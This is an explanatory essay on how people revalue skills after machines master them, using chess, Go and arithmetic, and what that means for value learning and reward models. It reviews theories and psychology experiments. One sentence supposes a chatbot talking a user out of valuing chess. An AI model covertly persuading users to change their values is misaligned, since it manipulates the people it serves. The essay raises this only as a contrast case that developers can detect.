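# How human values change when machines master a valued skill, and what that means for AI alignment

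## What can change when a machine masters a valued skill

People value some skills partly because only a few people, and no machines, have had them. When a machine can do the same thing as well or better, some people change how much they value the skill, its products, or whatever the machine still cannot do. These changes matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, because a system that serves human values may also change them.

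Chess is the usual example. According to the Computer History Museum, people in the West long regarded it as the peak of intellectual activity. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. Klowden and Tao observe in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that people largely gave up chess as a test of intelligence once engines could outplay masters by mechanically exploring possible moves.

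The game and Kasparov's skill at it stayed the same, but people may have revised their idea of intelligence, their opinion of what chess demands, or how much they cared about chess. A person can change any one of these without changing the others.

Mechanization of a capacity is the point at which a machine matches or surpasses skilled people at something people valued being able to do. Revaluation is any later change, up or down, in how much people value a skill, its products or a trait. It can be hard to say exactly when mechanization happens. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls drawing two serious matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available servers. By the time he wrote, a fifty-dollar program on a home computer would crush most grandmasters.

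### Reclassifying a task and valuing it less

Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The best-known version of the idea comes from a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler in about 1970. People usually quote it as a joke about a research field: artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler gives different words: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was commenting on how people see themselves. Many define humanity partly by an intelligence they suppose to be unique, he explains, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

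Pamela McCorduck described the same habit in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied that this was not thinking. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, points out that in McCorduck's account critics deny that a task needs real intelligence only after a machine has done it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand it. Alan Turing had expected this reaction. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) cites his remark that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

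Not everyone has this habit, and it is not always a mistake. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, was willing to say that Deep Blue was thinking. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) agreed with the sceptics that the machine was not intelligent. His reason was that it was too narrow, since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the sceptics' usual reason, that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, whether a computer or neurons carry them out.

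All of this concerns what people call intelligent, which can differ from what they value. Kabbach recounts in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) that calculating machines helped make numerical calculation a less important part of what intelligence tests measure. People still want their sums to be right, but Kabbach adds that they now place less value on a person's ability to get them right unaided. Conversely, someone may still believe that chess takes a fine mind but lose interest in it because a machine plays better.

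The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made both kinds of change at once, revising his view of what chess requires and how much it is worth. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program that could would have general intelligence and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. In February 1996, Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov, though it lost that first match. Hofstadter then told the New York Times, in a story that also ran as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Besides reclassifying chess in this way, he lowered his judgment of its worth, saying that he no longer thought it as lofty as music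 and writing. The first change doesn't require the second, since people admire sprinters without supposing that running takes a brilliant mind.

### Four kinds of value, and what they attach to

Final value is the worth a thing has for its own sake. A player who would care about finding a beautiful combination even if nobody else ever saw it values chess in this way. Such a player lost nothing when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) predicted that people would go on playing, with computers as infinitely patient tutors, and people did go on playing. Continued play alone does not prove that people value chess for its own sake, since some play for money or standing.

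A skill has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it brings about, such as money. Professionals earn prizes and teaching fees from chess. Early AI researchers expected chess to give them ideas, and opinion on this clearly changed. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had once thought chess was a central problem for AI. After Deep Blue, according to the Computer History Museum, he complained that work on chess had produced no new theories of how to imitate human intelligence. He could think chess was a poor research problem and still like the game as much as before.

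A skill has signal value when it is evidence of something else, such as intelligence or dedication. How good the evidence is depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong play} \mid \text{intelligent})}{P(\text{strong play} \mid \text{not intelligent})}$$

Hofstadter's 1979 forecast implied that a machine had almost no chance of playing strong chess without thinking deeply. Deep Blue showed that this was wrong. But strong play by a human may be as good a sign of deep thinking as it was before, and Hofstadter himself said that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. A person's strong play becomes weaker evidence when that person can secretly take moves from an engine, which is a different problem from losing to one.

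Positional value is the worth a skill has because few others possess it. Kabbach explains the AI effect by rarity, arguing that "intelligent" in modern usage means exceptional, and that an exceptional performance must be both good and rare. Calculators made correct arithmetic common, though it is still as good as before. Chess fits this account less well, because owning an engine does not make anyone a good player. Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue in May 1997 lowered his rank by one place if machines count as rivals, but left it unchanged if people compare themselves only with other people.

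We need to ask what people value as well as what kind of value has changed. They may value the skill, its products, their human origin, or the traits that machines still lack. Klowden and Tao explain that these can now be separated because AI can generate artworks and proofs without the thought processes that people used to need to make them. A reader who admired a proof in 1950 had no reason to distinguish between admiring the argument, the mathematician's skill, and the fact that a human had found it. Once machines write proofs too, she may admire the argument as much as before, admire the skill less, and find that she cares a good deal about who found the argument. The extra value people give a work when they believe a person made it is called the human premium.

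People can also come to place more value on traits that machines lack. When Hofstadter ranked chess lower, he praised music for dealing with mortality, resignation and joy, which he found missing from chess. Similarly, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people rate distinctively human traits as more essential to being human after reading about AI advances, a result they confusingly call the "AI effect".

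### New information or new values

Suppose a person really does prize chess less after 1997. She may have learned something about chess, or she may have come to care about different things. In a belief update, new information changes a person's judgment but not her underlying values. In a value change, what she cares about changes in a way that new information alone does not explain.

One question separates them: would full information beforehand have produced the later judgment? Say that she rated the worth of chess skill at $V_0$ before the machine's success and at $V_1$ after it, and let $V^*$ be the rating she would have given at the start had she known all the relevant facts. Then

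$$V_1 - V_0 = (V^* - V_0) + (V_1 - V^*)$$

where the first bracket is the belief update and the second the value change. If she went from 9 to 5, and full information would have put her at 6 from the beginning, three points of the fall come from what she learned and one from a change in what she cares about.

As Hofstadter tells it, his case looks like a belief update. He had admired chess as a creative activity on a level with the arts, then learned that a machine could win without anything he would call thought. Had he known this in 1979, he would probably have ranked chess lower then. But the machine's success may instead have made him care more about emotion than he used to, with the discovery about chess serving as the reason he gave. We cannot tell from an interview which explanation is right.

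It is hard to decide what "full information" should include. It was always true of chess that fast search can beat a champion, but cheap home programs that beat grandmasters did not exist until someone built them. A person who prizes rare abilities will value chess skill less in a world full of such programs, even though her values have not changed, so the imagined briefing has to describe the later world as well as the game. Nobody can observe $V^*$ directly, either. A researcher can ask people in advance how they would feel if a machine could do the thing, but they may predict their own reactions badly, and a thorough enough briefing might itself change what they care about.

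The distinction determines whether there is any endogenous drift, which is change in human values caused by the technology that people built to serve those values. If everyone's reaction to Deep Blue was a belief update, no values drifted. If some of it was value change, Deep Blue caused it without communicating with anyone, since reading the result in a newspaper was enough. When a chatbot talks a user out of loving chess, by contrast, its developers can look for the persuasion in transcripts and train against it.

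Alignment researchers worry about AI changing human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, lists harm to human values through people's interactions with autonomous agents among the prominent risks. But endogenous drift in values can happen without any such interaction, and a rule against manipulation would not prevent it.

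### How AI systems take in what people want

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI system can act on it. It is used because programmers cannot write down everything that people care about. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the system assumes that a person picks better options more often than worse ones. It then looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which the person's choices would be likely. But choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Someone who gives up chess lessons may enjoy chess less, or may have concluded that it no longer leads to a career, and the decision to quit does not show which.

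A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgments to predict which outputs people prefer, and then use to train an AI system. Typically, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and a common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time. When answer A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and when it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made, and the AI system then learns to produce answers that score highly. The scores reflect what the raters preferred when they were asked, and don't change until someone collects new judgments.

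Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of many people, or of one person at many times, into a single ranking or decision. The result can depend on the rule used. For example, three listeners might rate two pieces of music out of ten. Two give the machine's piece 6 and the human composer's 5, while the third gives the machine's 2 and the human's 9. The machine's piece wins by majority vote, two to one, but the human's wins by average score, 6.3 to 4.7. If the third listener would have sided with the other two a year ago, whoever combines the ratings also has to decide whether that earlier opinion still counts.

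### What would show a revaluation

To show that people's valuation of an object changed, a study has to measure how much comparable groups of people valued that same object before and after mechanization.

Researchers can accidentally change what they are asking people to judge. A survey that finds fewer people calling chess a sign of intelligence has measured how people classify chess, not how much they value it. If researchers ask about a player's skill in one year and about the games in a later one, they are comparing attitudes that can change independently.

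It is harder to find comparable people from before and after a machine's success. Krašovec notes that before 2016, writers described the board game Go as needing a creative intuition that machines could not have. That year AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and later critics treated Go as mere computation. In 2023 James Bridle grouped it with chess among narrow puzzles, which he contrasted with imagination and creativity. But the critics who dismissed Go were not the writers who had praised it, and Bridle may never have thought much of the game. A dismissal can also be misleading on its own. In 1996 the philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, so his scorn for the machine does not show that he had changed his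 mind.

Hofstadter is better evidence because he judged the same game in 1979 and again in 1996. But he is one man, and many things besides computer chess could have changed his tastes in those seventeen years. To attribute the change to the machine, a researcher would also need ratings over the same period from similar people who had not heard of its success, or the same people's ratings of a comparable skill that no machine had yet mastered.

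## Theories of why a machine's success would change a skill's worth

Hofstadter thought less of chess because it had turned out not to require thinking. Someone else might think less of it because cheap programs now play it well, and a third person might see no reason to. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have developed explanations for reactions like these, mostly without machines in mind. Five of these explanations lead to different predictions, and different evidence would count against each.

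### Skill as proof of intelligence

On the signal account, people prized chess because they took strong play as proof of a powerful mind. Deep Blue played strongly but could do nothing else, so strong play could no longer serve as that proof. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) also treat skill at Go partly as evidence. They regard Lee Sedol's eighteen world titles as signs of personal excellences that deserve praise, and consider the titles themselves neither good nor bad.

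Even after a machine masters a skill, a person's success at it can still be evidence of that person's abilities, as Hofstadter allowed in Kasparov's case. A crane lifts ten tonnes without muscles, but a person who lifts 200 kilograms must still be strong. Winning at chess becomes weaker evidence if people conclude that human players also win without much thought.

Hidden help can destroy a signal completely. Suppose one student in five is a gifted thinker, and 60% of gifted students and 5% of the others can write an excellent essay. Three in four excellent essays then come from gifted students. If every student secretly hands in an excellent essay written by a chatbot, only one in five comes from a gifted student, and the teacher can't use the essays to judge who is gifted.

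Researchers could test the signal account by varying what they tell people about how a machine succeeded. If the account is right, people told that the machine won by brute search should lower their opinion of the skill more than people told that it can reason about many subjects. If both groups lower it equally, the broken inference does not explain the drop. The account also fits chess better than writing or mathematics, since the chatbots that write essays and proofs are much less narrow than Deep Blue.

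Any fall in worth that does come about in this way is a belief update, since the person admires intelligence as much as before.

### Abundance, price and rank

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that economic growth cannot satisfy the desire for goods that people value, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce. He divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, producers can keep getting more output from the same labour. It includes services that can be mechanized without seeming worse to the consumer. The positional economy covers everything that is scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense, or that gets worse with crowding.

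Hirsch never defined a positional good exactly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old Masters qualify because nobody can make more of them. Manufacturers could make more of a status symbol, but each extra one would make owning it less satisfying. An undiscovered tourist destination is no longer undiscovered once enough people find it, even if it stays just as beautiful.

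Mechanization can move a product from the positional economy to the material one. If a program can write convincing string quartets on request, their price should fall, along with the prestige of commissioning one. People who want distinction are then likely to look for it in things still in fixed supply, such as first place in a competition or a manuscript handwritten by a dead composer.

The effect on new quartets by living composers is less clear. Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply matters little when good substitutes are available. If listeners accept the program's quartets as substitutes, human ones should lose value too. If they don't, human quartets are as scarce as before, or scarcer if composers give up. Which of these happens depends on whether listeners care who wrote the music, so it cannot be predicted from scarcity alone.

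Under the scarcity account, chess should have lost prestige gradually as cheap, strong programs spread, because Deep Blue's victory did not give anyone else a strong program. A sudden fall in May 1997, when Deep Blue won, would fit the signal account better.

A machine can change a person's rank in a skill sooner than it changes the supply of that skill. Lee announced his retirement in November 2019, more than three years after losing 4–1 to AlphaGo. As Danaher and Nyholm recount, he said that he was no longer "at the top" even if he became number one. Go had not become any easier for people, but Lee counted the machine as a rival. Taken at face value, his reason does not show a change in values, since he had wanted to be the best and learned that he could not be.

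### Difficulty competently overcome

According to the achievement account, a skill's worth lies in doing something hard and doing it well. The account grew partly out of a theory of games by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, but accepts rules that forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying it there, because those rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

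Thomas Hurka builds on this definition in the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006). He argues that good games are difficult, that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that loving an activity for its difficulty is a further good. To explain what makes an achievement greater, he offers a simple model. Each goal a person reaches counts for one unit, plus one for every other goal reached as a means to it:

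$$V = \sum_i (1 + s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of goals that served goal $i$. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7. If four of them serve two others, two each, and those two serve one final goal, the total is $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 + 7 = 17$. A chess player who copies an engine's moves reaches the final goal without achieving the goals that would have served it, so the total is only about 1. The total doesn't depend on what anyone else can do, so a machine's success doesn't change it for a player who works out the moves.

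The philosopher Gwen Bradford reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a summary of her book *Achievement*, she defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product may have no value in itself, such as standing on top of Everest. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. She argues that achievements are good because they exercise two characteristic human capacities, reason and the will.

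Critics have questioned how much of this worth comes from effort. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, imagines a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without trying hard. On Bradford's view, it is hard to explain why these poems are achievements for her. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) would fix this by counting as an achievement any activity that fully exercises one or more of a range of human capacities. On either view, a machine that writes good poems does not diminish the poet's achievement.

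Hurka allows one exception. He thinks an activity gains extra worth when it produces something good that would not otherwise exist. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, practicing medicine the old way would lack that extra worth. Chess never had it, so by this reasoning doctors lose more when a machine masters medicine than Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Danaher and Nyholm make a similar argument about paid work. They hold that an achievement is greater when the output is more valuable, when the worker contributes more to it and when the work takes more effort, and that automation tends to reduce all three. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) replies that automation may remove some achievements and open up others, so workers need not have fewer overall.

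Hurka and Bradford write about what feats are worth, not what people will think of them. If someone stopped admiring chess in 1997, they can answer that he was mistaken. Their views yield a testable prediction only if we add that people admire feats for their difficulty. Then people who agree that a feat is as hard for a human as it ever was should admire it as much as before. If they didn't, Hurka would have some reason to worry, because he starts from the public's admiration for athletes, as shown by the honours Canada gives its hockey players.

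People kept playing chess after Deep Blue, but this supports the achievement view less than it seems to. In his half of *Games and the Good*, John Tasioulas contends that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. Someone who played chess for the sake of play would also have had no reason to stop.

### Traits that set people apart

On the identity account, people respond to a capable machine as they might to a rival group, by attaching less importance to what they share with it and more to what sets them apart. Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, argues that increasingly sophisticated humanoid robots will keep people searching for the defining traits of humanity. Her example is Sophia, a robot that received honorary Saudi citizenship and appeared at a United Nations meeting, and so might seem to fit Aristotle's description of humans as political animals. Few people would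 conclude that Sophia is human, so they may look for another trait that it lacks. Friedman supports this with philosophical argument, not experiments.

The account works only if people see the machine as a rival. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Danaher and Nyholm quote, wrote that AlphaGo's victory "did not feel like a win for humanity", as curing a disease or landing on the moon did. Yet people built AlphaGo, just as they built the moon rocket. Her reaction is easier to understand if she saw the program as humanity's opponent. Researchers could test the role of rivalry by describing the same system to some people as a competitor and to others as an accomplishment of human engineers. If both groups then raised their ratings of distinctively human traits equally, rivalry would not explain the rise.

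The ratings might also move the other way. Friedman suggests that people who see machines behave like humans may come to think of humans as more like machines. They might then see less reason to treat empathy or moral judgment as special.

Of the five accounts, this one most plausibly involves value change, because people learn nothing about how much kindness is worth when a machine wins at Go. But they may only be remembering what they already cared about. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how solving problems faster could make a system "superhuman" if it lacked conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. Someone who had always agreed with her but seldom thought about it might rate empathy higher after reading about AI, without having changed their values.

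### Labour and the maker's hand

People often take effort as a sign of quality, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt tested it in 2004 by varying how long people were told the same works had taken to make. Participants rated a poem more highly, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. Participants also tended to prefer whichever of two Deborah Kleven paintings they believed had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

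The evidence has since become less clear. Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in 2023. According to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the painting result replicated, but the poem result failed to replicate once and was mixed in a revised attempt. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people infer from effort depends on whether they are thinking of good art as a product of effort or of talent.

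If effort matters only as a clue to quality, it should matter less when people can judge quality for themselves. Kruger and his colleagues found signs of this when they asked people to rate medieval armour. Being told that the armour took 110 hours to make, rather than 15, influenced people more if they saw a blurred picture than if they saw a sharp one. By this reasoning, music that a program composed in seconds should seem worse at first because it seems effortless, then better as listeners get to know it.

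People may also care about the maker regardless of quality. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), the psychologists Newman and Bloom asked people in five experiments to imagine an original object and a duplicate of it. The results supported the idea that people value the original more because they see it as a unique creative performance and because the artist physically touched it. Authenticity and scarcity can also strengthen each other. *The Vanity of Small Differences* reports that, in this research, the amount of contact with the artist mattered much more when there was one original than when there were 100.

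*Mind in the Object* argues from six experiments that people value handmade things more than machine-made ones when they see the object as expressing something and believe its maker controlled how that expression took physical form. This suggests that people will pay extra for a handmade vase but perhaps not for a handmade dishcloth. The artist's touch should also add little value to a novel on a screen, though readers could still value the novel as a creative performance. This authenticity account would be wrong about vases if people valued a potter's vase no more than an identical machine-made one, even when they knew which was which.

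Such a preference need not be new, since buyers had little occasion to show it before machines made convincing vases.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table compares the accounts as they apply after a machine has mastered a skill. "Product" means the kind of thing the skill produces, whoever makes it, and "human-made work" means examples of the product that people know a person made.

| Account | The skill | The product | Human-made work | Remaining human traits |
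|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Falls if people decide it needs little intelligence, or suspect hidden help | No change | Earns its maker less credit for intelligence | Rise if they still indicate intelligence |
| Scarcity and position | Falls if machines replace skilled people or count as rivals | Falls in price and prestige as supply grows | Holds or rises if buyers reject substitutes, otherwise falls | Rise if they are rare and in demand |
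| Achievement | No change, apart from worth that came from useful results | No change | No change if the work was as hard for its maker | No change |
| Group identity | Falls as a mark of being human | No clear prediction | Rises if people see it as expressing something machines lack | Rise |
| Effort and authenticity | Holds where people value the maker's labour | Falls when it seems effortless | Keeps a premium over machine-made work | No clear prediction |

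The achievement and scarcity theories conflict most directly. Difficulty and rarity usually go together, because few people can do what is hard. But chess engines make excellent moves common while leaving them just as hard for a person to find. If club players agree that a grandmaster's combination is as difficult for a human as it was in 1990 but admire it less, they did not admire it only for its difficulty. If they admire it as much as ever, the scarcity theory seems to be wrong.

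A defender of the scarcity account can reply that players compared people only with other people, among whom grandmasters are still rare. That may be true, but the defender has to commit to that comparison before seeing whether prestige falls. Otherwise the account fits either outcome, because the defender can count machines as rivals if prestige falls and ignore them if it holds.

The signal and identity accounts are harder to tell apart because under both, people may shift from valuing chess to valuing some other trait. To separate them, researchers would need to ask about a trait that machines lack but that is weak evidence of intelligence, such as the ability to feel pain. If people rated that trait as more important after reading about AI, then of the two, only the identity account could explain the change.

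### Running, mental arithmetic and the cable car

People still admire runners, though cars have long been faster, so a skill can keep its standing after a machine surpasses it. The achievement account predicts this, since a car does not make a sprint easier for the sprinter. Messengers once ran because nothing faster could carry the news, and their running has lost the extra worth that Hurka gives to useful results. But sprinting does not show that the achievement account is right, because the other accounts can also explain why people admire sprinters. The fastest runner is still first among people, and a fast time is still good evidence of fitness.

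A cable car makes it easy to reach a summit but leaves the climb as hard as before. It may even give climbing a new kind of worth. When walking was the only way up, some people walked because they had to, like the farmer without a harvester. Now anyone who walks has chosen the harder way, and Hurka counts loving difficulty for its own sake as a further good. Bradford notices a similar choice in people who bake bread or brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. Mechanization can therefore turn a chore into something like a game. But a climber who went up for the solitude has lost something, and Hirsch's idea of crowding explains that loss better than difficulty does.

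Mental arithmetic is the hardest case for the achievement account. Multiplying two six-digit numbers in one's head is as hard as it was before calculators, but people value unaided arithmetic less, as Kabbach observed. Hurka could answer that arithmetic was never much of an achievement, because he allows that a feat that repeats the same kind of step may have little worth. On that view, people valued it mainly because employers needed correct sums or because it seemed a sign of intelligence.

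This answer is plausible, but it limits what the achievement account can explain. Difficulty may be only a small part of why people valued a skill, so the skill's overall standing can collapse even if its difficulty is still valued. People may also stop practising a skill that remains an achievement. Bradford accepts that washing all one's clothes by hand would be an achievement, but thinks most people have more valuable achievements to pursue. A fall in the number of people doing mental arithmetic therefore doesn't refute her account.

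### Discovery instead of difficulty

A mathematician might object that she never cared about difficulty. She wanted to find out whether a theorem was true and would have welcomed an easier proof. A climber can still go up a mountain that others have climbed, but the mathematician cannot be the one to settle a question once a machine has published a proof.

Arpaly's review suggests a reply. She points out that someone who is proud of having written a dissertation is proud of having worked for the knowledge as well as of having it. A magic pill that supplied the same knowledge would leave out the achievement. If the mathematician would feel she had missed something by taking the pill, she wanted more than the answer. Bradford's account also allows for discovery, since she counts the development of penicillin as an achievement despite the luck involved.

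The reply is only partly successful. Scripter reports an argument by Knell and Rüther, who think that full automation would stop workers from rationally intending to bring about valuable results. The mathematician can exercise the same abilities by working through a proof without looking at the machine's version, as students do with textbook exercises. But she cannot sensibly set out to give the world a result it already has. Hurka's remarks about push-button cures imply that her work would be worth less than the original discovery would have been.

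When a machine proves a theorem that a mathematician was working on, how much she loses depends on what she wanted. She gains if she wanted only the answer, but if she wanted to be first, she loses a positional good that a colleague could have taken just as easily. Asking her afterward may not settle which she wanted, because people sometimes adjust what they say they wanted to fit what they can still have. It would help to ask mathematicians beforehand whether they would mind losing to a machine more than losing to a colleague. If they would, neither wanting the answer nor wanting to be first explains the difference, but the identity account might.

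## Experiments that tell people about AI progress

An experiment can rule out outside influences like those that might explain why Hofstadter came to think less of chess. Researchers randomly assign people to read about AI or about something else, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers attribute the difference to the reading. Psychologists have used this method mainly to test the identity account, which predicts that people will give less importance to what they share with machines and more to what they don't.

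### Twenty traits and an article about trees

Santoro and Monin became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people sounded defensive about the news and turned to talking about what AI couldn't yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). In 2023 they published five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

The researchers began by listing twenty human attributes. They thought people share ten of them with AI: logic, language, memory, communication, computation, forecasting, following rules, recognizing faces, detecting sounds and sensing temperatures. They considered the other ten distinctively human: culture, beliefs, desires, humour, morality, spirituality, personality, relationships, happiness and love. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all twenty,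 even computation, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main test, half of the roughly 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than people who had read about trees.

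The third study tested whether reading about any nonhuman thing in human terms has the same effect. The fourth tested whether the whole result could be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. In the fifth, mentioning advances in AI was enough to raise the ratings. Monin told Simmons that the increase appeared every time. Demand may still explain part of the effect, because the fourth study ruled it out only as the sole cause.

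Half of the identity account's prediction failed. Santoro and Monin had expected people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes as less essential to human nature, but participants didn't. Santoro concluded that people still consider logic central to human nature even if humans are no longer the best at it. But the people in his first study thought humans were still better at logic than AI, so the experiments don't show how people react once they believe a machine has overtaken them. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

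It is also unclear why the ratings of distinctive attributes rose. The results don't fit well with the explanation that the AI article simply changed what people compared humans with. Nearly all twenty attributes set humans apart from trees, but only ten clearly set them apart from AI. If readers had just picked out what separates humans from the thing they had read about, the AI article should have lowered ratings of logic and left ratings of love unchanged. The ratings also can't show whether the article changed people's values or only reminded them of what they already cared about.

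### When agency becomes less important

Psychologists often divide the mind into agency, the capacity to think and act (as in planning or self-control), and experience, the capacity to feel (as in hunger or fear). In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ratings of agency showed the fall that Santoro and Monin had looked for.

Their first experiment divided 240 people in China into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in the second and 5.01 in the third. The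 first group's average was a little under half a standard deviation below that of the group that read nothing.

A second experiment with 350 people produced a similar fall in the importance of agency, from 5.27 to 4.85. Ratings of experience hardly differed, at 6.19 and 6.12.

These results seem to contradict Santoro and Monin in two ways, since the threatened trait lost importance and the alternative did not gain any. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no drop in importance because they covered abilities people had long thought machines had, such as computation. They also note that everyone in their second experiment read about some kind of robot, which may have made feelings seem important to both groups. Ratings of experience were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

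The explanation about long-shared abilities is incomplete, because communication appears on both lists. The wording of the question may matter more. Someone who thinks planning is essential to being human might read that ChatGPT plans well, conclude that planning is essential to robots too, and move her answer from 5 towards the midpoint of 4. She would still think planning matters just as much to being human. Santoro and Monin's question, which doesn't mention robots, would not pick up this change. The average stayed above 4 in all three groups of the first experiment, so people still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

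The two teams also classified morality differently. Santoro and Monin listed it as distinctively human, while Xu and colleagues counted it as part of agency. Reading about AI should therefore make morality seem more essential in one set of experiments and less essential in the other. Averages over a whole list of traits can hide how ratings of a single trait changed.

Xu and colleagues argue that agency loses importance because capable robots threaten people's sense of being distinct. They measured this threat by asking, for example, whether robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. In the second experiment, the threat accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in the importance of agency. In a third experiment, with 330 people, they tried to change the threat directly. One group read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and the other read that robots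 and humans work in fundamentally different ways. The groups' threat scores differed by 1.6 points, but their ratings of agency differed by only 0.2. The passages also made claims about whether robots have humanlike agency, so even this small difference may come from people's beliefs about robots rather than a wish to stay special.

### Emotional machines and less human people

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) argue that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as more human and see actual humans as slightly less human. Psychologists call this assimilation, because one judgment moves towards the other. When the two judgments move apart, they call it contrast.

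In one experiment, 280 people read about either AI that could understand emotions and respond with empathy or AI that was bad at this. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Reading about emotionally skilled AI raised AI's rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78.

Participants then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to enter a draw for an Amazon or a Costco gift card. Of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as less concern for the workers, though an article that praises AI might also make people like a technology company more. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of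 customer service staff. Of those who had read about an emotionally responsive virtual assistant, 37% donated, compared with 50% of those who had read about an assistant that only summarized customers' details.

A machine's emotional ability seems to affect how much people dehumanize others more than its intelligence does. In a study of 651 people, those who read about a virtual therapist gave other people an average dehumanization score of 3.12 on a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean seeing people as less human. The average was 2.92 after reading about a sophisticated program for medical diagnosis and 2.86 after reading about a simple one that summarized surveys. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

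An experiment with 451 people showed how the effect can reverse. Kim and McGill showed them a video of a humanoid robot called Atlas either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or doing parkour. Some people also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. The average dehumanization scores were:

| What people read about the robot | Dancing | Parkour |
|---|---|---|
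| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| X-ray and other superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human than the parkour robot did when the robots had ordinary abilities, but more human when they had superhuman X-ray vision. If people had been belittling humans because machines outdid them, X-ray vision should have made the dehumanization worse. The differences are all small, at about a third of a point, and the experiment lacked a control group that saw no robot.

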